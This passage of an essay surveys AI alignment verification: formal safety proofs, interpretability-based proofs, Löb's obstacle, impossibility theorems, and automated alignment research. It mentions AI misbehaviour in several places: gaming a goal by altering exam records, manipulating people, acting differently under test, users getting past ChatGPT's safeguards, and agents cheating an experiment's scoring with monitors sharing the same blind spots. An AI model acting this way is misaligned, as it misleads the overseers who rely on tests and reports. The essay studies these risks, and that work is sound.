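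The second step is reasonable, since parts that share no concepts can't easily combine their conclusions. But translators between pairs of parts might work as well as one shared set of concepts. The proof also has a gap here. After the mapping, each reasoning step still acts only on the copy of its own part's concepts, so if the copies don't overlap, a chain of reasoning that starts in one part never reaches another. Williams has a function called bridging for carrying reasoning between parts, but the proof doesn't derive it from the mapping.

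The third step assumes that a coherence test exists and always gives an answer, but a related result is a reason for caution. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proves that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. The proof uses Rice's theorem, under which no general method can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. To avoid this limit, the paper proposes building AI systems only from operations already proved to be aligned. Williams could try something similar for coherence, but he would first have to define his six functions precisely enough to prove things about them.

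Coherence is also weaker than alignment. Williams defines it as keeping meanings consistent from one reasoning step to the next, and writes that it is "not about truth per se". An AI could use the word "diamond" with perfect consistency while dismantling cities to make diamonds from their carbon. In an online discussion, Williams distinguished reasoning that converges on truth from reasoning that only reinforces its own coherence, and presented a functional model as the way to tell them apart, but the definition in his proof doesn't make that distinction.

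The argument depends most on its fourth step. Williams relies on his own unpublished manuscripts for the claim that no other known structure would do. Even if that claim is true, it covers only structures people know now, and others may be possible. AlphaDev, for example, found a sorting routine shorter than the shortest one people knew. Williams lists the search for alternatives to his model as future work, so he hasn't ruled them out.

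Williams's proof is nearly circular. He assumes that the functional model contains a working coherence test and that its six functions can be combined to produce every coherent reasoning step, then concludes that a system with the model stays coherent. He writes that only his model meets the requirements "by definition". This is like defining a perfect lock as one that no burglar can open, then proving that a house with a perfect lock is safe from burglars.

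Williams offers case studies as evidence. In one, officials repeatedly turned down a development project whose projected impact per dollar was 750 times that of the alternatives. He concludes that their institutions lacked the functions of evaluation, modelling and stability, but he made this diagnosis after the fact, and it would fit almost any bad decision.

Even a sound version of the theorem would have little bearing on whether people need to understand AI. It concerns the functions a system contains, and a system could contain all six in a form nobody could understand. Williams would need a further argument to show that developers must know the model.

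Springer Nature Communities' *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment* gives a reason for the opposite conclusion. It argues that the abilities that make intelligence general, such as exploring and forming new goals, may lead an AI away from human norms. If so, a complete model of intelligence might explain why alignment is hard to guarantee without providing a guarantee.

### Does a theory of intelligence reveal what a system wants?

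One critic of Mayer's proposal thinks that people can learn little about a particular system's goals from the principles of intelligence. The critic argues that programmers would never finish entering facts such as "tires are black" by hand, and that a learning algorithm that found those facts would produce a huge collection of entries such as "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36". The AI's goals would refer to these unlabelled entities, however well people understood the algorithm. The critic points out that machine learning already combines simple methods with complicated contents.

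Mayer answers that a system with such entries would still improve on a neural network, and that people who understood the algorithm could make it produce tidier contents. His example is modular addition, which is far easier to follow in a few lines of Python than in a network that adds by rotation. The critic replies that ordinary tasks depend on far more learned detail than modular addition does. A fairer comparison, in the critic's view, would be between an image classifier with 100 million weights and one with 5 million lines of Python and a million meaningless variable names. The Python version would be only somewhat easier to understand.

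Mayer and the critic also disagree about control. Mayer suggests that people could limit how far ahead a system looks if they understood how it searches for plans. The critic objects that nobody knows how far ahead a system must look to become dangerous, and that a harmful plan may be simpler than the intended one. For instance, if a school asks an AI to raise its exam results, altering the records may take fewer steps than teaching the pupils.

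Some alignment problems may follow from facts so general that no theory of intelligence will remove them. The critic compares this to ruling out perpetual motion machines, which physicists can do without understanding string theory. For example, an AI that can learn how an engine works can learn human psychology the same way, and manipulating people is useful for many goals, even designing a better solar cell.

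Another commenter gives a better reason to want a theory. If people knew how to design a planner that would pursue any target they gave it, the goal would be a separate part that they could inspect or replace without disturbing the rest of the system. Training currently produces abilities and goals together. Separating them would make faults easier to correct, but people would still have to state the goal in terms the planner could use. According to a further reply, the goal might also generalise badly or shift as the system learned.

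The critic accepts that understanding intelligence would help alignment researchers, but doubts it would improve the chances of a good outcome. If someone published the code of a misaligned superintelligence tomorrow, researchers could learn a lot from it, but anyone could run it. Here the critic agrees with Soares about the order of events. Whether a theory helps therefore depends partly on who has it first and what they do with it.

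### Which difficulties would be new?

Most of the difficulties that a machine-discovered model of intelligence would pose for alignment already exist. Developers can't state human values completely, they often can't tell why a correction worked, and nobody can read a trained network's goals from its weights. These problems would remain even if people understood the model's principles.

Opacity would add to these difficulties in two ways. Language models learn from human writing, so their concepts often resemble ours even when their calculations are obscure. The critic of Mayer's proposal counts this as a possible safety advantage that a new kind of AI might lack. An AI built on an unfamiliar model could lose much of that overlap, leaving people with fewer shared concepts for expressing a goal. Developers could also lose their understanding of the training procedure. If an opaque rule controlled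 how a system learned, they would know less about how it would respond to a correction or what its successors would become.

A good model would create another danger, whether or not anyone understood it, by making AI easier to run. The critic expects directly designed intelligence to need far less computing power than current methods, and thinks human-level AI could eventually run on a single consumer graphics card. Many people could then run it, and governments would find it much harder to make them all follow the same safety rules.

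## Can an AI be trusted if nobody understands how it thinks?

Passengers board aircraft without understanding jet engines because engineers who understand the engines have certified them. No engineer could certify an opaque model of intelligence in this way, so it would need another kind of check. Researchers have proposed mathematical proofs, explanations that only machines read, and evidence from behaviour, but each would still require people to understand something.

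### A proof that a small program can check

A proof is easy to check even when it is extremely hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point to Metamath, a system for computer-checked mathematics, which has a proof checker of only 300 lines of Python. If an AI wrote a program together with a proof that the program meets a specification, people would have to trust the checker but not the AI.

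Computer scientists call such a program proof-carrying code. In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI systems may discover the algorithms and write both the code and the proof. People control the specification, with help from AI, and no AI may write the checker. Drones, computer chips and DNA-synthesis machines would then operate only with a valid proof of safety.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, group this plan with several similar ones and divide the work into parts:

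- The **world model** describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** provides a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI controls the heater in a chemical tank (the numbers here are invented). The specification is that the liquid must never exceed 100°C. In the world model, the temperature rises by 3°C a minute when the heater is on and falls by 1°C a minute when it is off, give or take half a degree. Once a minute, a safety switch checks the temperature and keeps the heater off for the next minute if the liquid is at 95°C or above.

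If the liquid is below 95°C, a minute of heating can't take it past 98.5°C. If it is at 95°C or above, the heater stays off and the liquid cools by at least half a degree a minute. So liquid that starts below 95°C never passes 98.5°C. This proof doesn't depend on how the AI decides when to heat the liquid, so it holds even if nobody understands the AI.

However, the proof applies only to the tank in the world model. If the real liquid starts a reaction that produces its own heat, it may boil over even though the proof is valid. The specification also ignores fumes, so the AI could poison the operators without violating it.

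### Who understands the world model?

An engineer can judge whether a model of a tank is good enough, but judging a model for an AI that designs medicines is much harder because the model would have to cover how molecules harm people. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and to overestimate the possible effects where feasible. They admit that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them.

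An AI might write a better world model than people could, but it might use concepts that people don't share. The checker could then confirm that a variable always stays below its limit even though nobody knows whether that variable measures harm. This is the diamond problem from the previous section. Under this approach, people need to understand the specification, and enough of the world model to judge whether it matches reality, but they don't need to understand the AI or the proof.

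Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AI. They argue that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to violate safety, and a powerful AI may find it. This is right in principle, because if the system is safe, a complete list of everything the computer could do would prove it. But 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, so a proof could exist but be far too long for anyone to find. Failing to find one is therefore weak evidence that a system is unsafe.

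### From a general safeguard to cybersecurity

Dalrymple tried to put these ideas into practice through Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme has since changed direction. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the programme's second technical area, which was meant to support a general-purpose system, as cancelled. In November, ARIA (2025) published an interview describing a broader plan for the first area, which builds tools. These were mainly meant to verify the control of physical equipment, but would now also cover software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents.

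In May 2026 the programme narrowed its applications to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to the rapid advance of AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes tools that "fleets of AI agents" would use to produce formally verified work.

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hardest steps were writing the code and proving that it met the specification. AI systems have since become much better at proofs, as OpenAI's machine-checked mathematics shows. The choice of cybersecurity suggests that world models and specifications are now the main obstacles. A rule that nobody may enter a computer without valid credentials is quite easy to specify, and most of the relevant world is a machine that engineers designed. Tegmark and Omohundro contrast such tasks with formalising a requirement like "don't drive humanity extinct".

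### Shorter proofs from better explanations

The tank proof didn't require looking inside the AI. Sometimes people want a guarantee about the network itself, for example that it answers at least 95% of questions correctly. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues proved guarantees like this for small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number in a list.

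If each list has four numbers, and each number has 64 possible values, there are 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, but the proof is long and doesn't explain how the network works. Testing every input also becomes impossible for larger networks. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has more than 10⁴⁶ possible inputs that are ten fragments long.

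Knowing how the network works allows a shorter proof. These networks attend most to the largest number in the list and copy it to the output. A proof can check how much more the network attends to each number than to each smaller one. It repeats this for every possible last number in the list, because the last number also affects attention. That takes about 64³ checks, or 262,144, instead of 16.8 million.

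The shorter proof may guarantee a lower accuracy. For example, it might guarantee the right answer only when the largest number is at least 2 more than every other number. About 91% of lists meet this condition, so the proof would guarantee only about 91% accuracy even if the network were always right. Gross and colleagues compared 102 computer-assisted proof strategies across 151 networks. They found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network's mechanism, and that more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave guarantees closer to the network's actual accuracy.

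This suggests a way to score explanations without reading them. An AI could propose an explanation of a network and turn it into a proof, and a computer could check the proof's length and the accuracy it guarantees. People would still have to understand what the proof guarantees and for which inputs. In the experiment, though, people had worked out the mechanism themselves.

A later study by Wilson Wu and colleagues, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), applied the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. The proofs ran three times as fast as checking every pair, but they guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks. This is progress on a harder mechanism, though the problem is still tiny.

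Small errors make the method hard to scale. A real network's weights never exactly match the mechanism in the explanation, and a proof must allow for the possibility that all the errors push the answer the wrong way. If there are 100 errors of up to 0.01 each, the proof has to allow for a total error of 1. If the errors had random directions, they would mostly cancel out, and the total would typically be about 0.1.

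### Explanations that only machines read

The Alignment Research Center wants what it calls heuristic explanations, in which we can assume such errors cancel unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu describe this kind of reasoning. Suppose an AI does something dangerous only when two internal signals are both active, and each is active on one input in 1,000. From these figures alone, we can prove only that the AI does it on at most one input in 1,000. In a heuristic argument, we presume the signals are independent and estimate one input in a million. If we then notice that the same event often triggers both signals, we raise the estimate.

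People don't have to be able to read a heuristic explanation. It could be as large and strange as the network it explains, as long as a computer can find and use it. The Center hopes to use such explanations to detect when an AI behaves normally for an abnormal reason. In its example of the diamond in the vault, a computer would first explain why the AI predicts a picture of a diamond in ordinary cases, when the diamond is there. If a thief then put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the AI would make the same prediction, but the old explanation would not account for it, so the computer would raise an alarm.

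People would need to understand which behaviour the computer was explaining, be confident that the ordinary cases really were ordinary, and have good rules for judging explanations. Christiano and colleagues left finding such rules as an open problem. Unlike a proof, a heuristic estimate can be badly wrong if nobody notices a connection between two events.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested a related idea in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated how often a small language model would produce outputs too rare to turn up in random testing. One method extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and another searched for inputs that led to the rare output. Both did better than random testing, but the search did better than the extrapolation, which relied more on the model's internals. However, the extrapolation was much simpler than the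 explanations the Center hopes to find.

### Approving a successor without predicting it

An AI that designs a smarter successor can't predict exactly what the successor will do. If it could, it would already be as smart as the successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call the problem of trusting such a successor "Vingean reflection", after the writer Vernor Vinge. The Deep Blue team faced a mild version of this problem. They couldn't predict the program's moves, but they had good reason to expect those moves to help it win.

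Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to formalize this kind of confidence in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They imagined an AI that acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal. It uses a mathematical theory, T, for its proofs, and tries to build a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.

1. The AI knows that its successor will do something only after proving in T that the action is good.
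2. It doesn't know which actions the successor will choose, so it can't examine their proofs in advance.
3. It must therefore show that whenever T proves an action good, the action really is good.
4. So T has to prove that its own proofs can be trusted.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out the last step. It states that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P, even when P is a false statement such as 0 = 1. If T proved that all its own proofs were reliable, it would therefore prove every statement, including that every action is good, and its proofs would be worthless.

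The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence, L, that means "if T proves L, then P is true". Assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". Now suppose T proves L. T can verify its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves L, and therefore proves P. By the assumption, P is then true. So if T proves L, then P is true, which is what L states. The same reasoning works within T, so T proves L and, by the steps above, also proves P.

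The AI can avoid this obstacle by giving its successor a slightly weaker theory, because a strong theory can be used to prove that a weaker one is reliable. But the successor must then give its own successor a weaker theory still. An AI that starts ten levels up runs out after ten generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to continue the sequence without end, but these had drawbacks.

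Later researchers replaced certainty with probability. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns, roughly speaking, to treat its own later probabilities as reliable. The method is far too slow for practical use.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan avoids part of the obstacle, because a checker examines each proof as it arrives. Someone who sees a proof needs only its steps, not a general guarantee that the formal system is reliable. The obstacle arises when the AI has to approve all its successor's future proofs in advance. Even if someone overcame it, people would still have to understand the goal that each generation passes on and what the proofs assume about the world.

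### Can a system be safe, trusted and general?

A recent theorem concerns the trust that people place in an AI. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, claim that no system can have all the properties in their title. They define these unusually strictly:

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Safe | The system never gives a false answer, though it may say "don't know" |
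| Trusted | People assume that the system is safe |
| Artificial general intelligence | The system has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution |

The basic proof uses a program that closely resembles Charlesworth's CheckMate. The program queries an AI system, A, about whether the program itself will stop, and A always answers eventually.

```
if A says that this program will stop:
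    loop forever
otherwise:
    stop
```

If A is safe, it can't answer that the program will stop, because that answer would be wrong. But the program does stop when A doesn't give that answer, and anyone who trusts A can work this out. They have then solved a problem that A can't, so A is not an artificial general intelligence by this definition.

In this simple version people don't need to trust A, because they can run the program and watch it stop. Trust matters in the full version, where the program accepts many inputs and has to stop on all of them. The program can run other programs that A has approved, so people know it always stops only if they assume A's approvals are correct. A can't safely make the same assumption about itself. This resembles Löb's obstacle, where others can rely on a system in a way it can't rely on itself.

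The theorem also covers programs that might enter a harmful state. Any system that checks whether programs are harmless will be unable to certify some harmless program. This reduces usefulness more than safety, because people can refuse to run any program without a certificate. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that give probabilities. If a system's stated probabilities are always within 0.25 of the true ones, it must answer "don't know" for some program that stops at least 99% of the time.

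These definitions don't match ordinary use. An AI that gave a terrorist accurate instructions for making a nerve agent would be "safe", while one that got the date of a battle wrong would not. People also trust doctors and pilots without assuming they never make mistakes. The definition of general intelligence is just as demanding. A program could ask Alice, a careful mathematician, whether it will stop, then run forever if she says "yes" and stop otherwise. Alice can't correctly answer "yes", although her colleagues can see that the program will stop. Nobody would conclude from this that Alice lacks human-level intelligence.

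The version published in 2026, Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, uses more modest terms, replacing "safe" with "accurate" and "artificial general intelligence" with "human-level reasoning". "Accurate" is a much better name for a system that makes no false claims, but "human-level reasoning" still sets a standard that Alice would fail. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their examples are worst cases and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also point out that retraining a system to handle one such program doesn't help, because someone can write a new program about the retrained system.

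Other researchers draw broader conclusions from similar mathematics. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) concludes that impossibility results rule out complete guarantees of security. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that people can hope for safer AI but never for perfectly safe AI, and that safer isn't good enough when human survival is at stake. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) accepts that people can check a general AI's alignment at one moment, but claims that no algorithm can extend that check to the AI after it changes itself.

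These results are about methods meant to work for every possible program. They don't show that any particular program lacks a proof of safety. Yampolskiy himself says that people can fully verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program. Developers could require a new proof for each new version of an AI and reject any version without one, though this might rule out most of the useful versions.

### What a clean record is worth

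Developers currently judge AI systems mostly by testing them. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver to intervene. They say that its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, if it drives in the same conditions. Even this is optimistic, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of covering its first million without a failure. Being 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million miles without a failure.

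Even a long record can become an unreliable guide when conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they got used to them. An AI might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. KataGo similarly had a weakness that its winning record did not reveal.

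### Alignment methods chosen by their results

AI systems can now use tests to search for alignment methods. In the main experiment of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

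The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result each method closed. Raising a benchmark from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half of the gap. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks by taking a geometric mean, which favours methods that improve all of them. A method that closed 64% of one gap and 16% of another would score 32%, and one that left any one benchmark unimproved would score zero. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

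The methods worked beyond the tests the agents had practised on. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and to nearly all the tests in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversation.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, giving them up to eight hours each. For each fault, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of those attempts would have scored well by luck.

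People can understand these methods fairly well, unlike Disco103's learning rule. Each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before it saw the result, and a monitor checked the paper against the code. Most methods were also variations on known ones. Of the methods targeting the tendency to seek power, 95% trained the model to prefer the better of two answers. But people still don't understand how the training changes the model, so they can't tell when the improvement might fail.

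Chen and colleagues say they haven't tested several conditions, including whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some faults might appear only when an AI works for days, which makes each experiment slow, and there are no benchmarks for faults that nobody has thought of. When agents practised on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, so the choice of tests matters a great deal.

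Another experiment came closer to an AI approving its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. About 2,400 examples raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet had chosen the data to do well in the same kind of audit that produced the score. The result is promising for the ten faults, but gives little evidence about the model's behaviour outside them.

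### When many tests share the same mistake

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that research done by AI could produce a convincing but false case that a system is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. The paper distinguishes tasks with clear answers, such as running an experiment, from judgments that experts often get wrong, such as what the experiment implies about an AI in use. If people train AIs to produce research that reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

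Some of an AI's mistakes may also be unlike human ones. An AI testing another AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the AI being tested. Later, AIs doing research might support their conclusions with arguments in unfamiliar concepts, which people couldn't check at all.

More evidence may help less than it seems to. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 1 in 1,024. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and they all miss the fault when the assumption is wrong, the chance is just over 10%. Each study could be competent, and together they would look like overwhelming evidence of safety.

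In Chen and colleagues' experiment, monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. But Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, monitored the code, and confirmed the suspected cases of cheating, so all three roles may share any blind spot it has.

Other sciences correct such mistakes by trying again. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on this process, because they might discover their mistake by releasing a dangerous AI.

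To trust an AI based on its behaviour, people would have to understand what the tests measure, how the conditions of use differ from the tests, and which assumptions the tests share. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that AI systems could replace a huge body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. Another AI would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, to check that nothing important was missing. Reviewers would have far less to read, but they would still have to judge whether the conclusions applied to an AI more capable than any they had tested.
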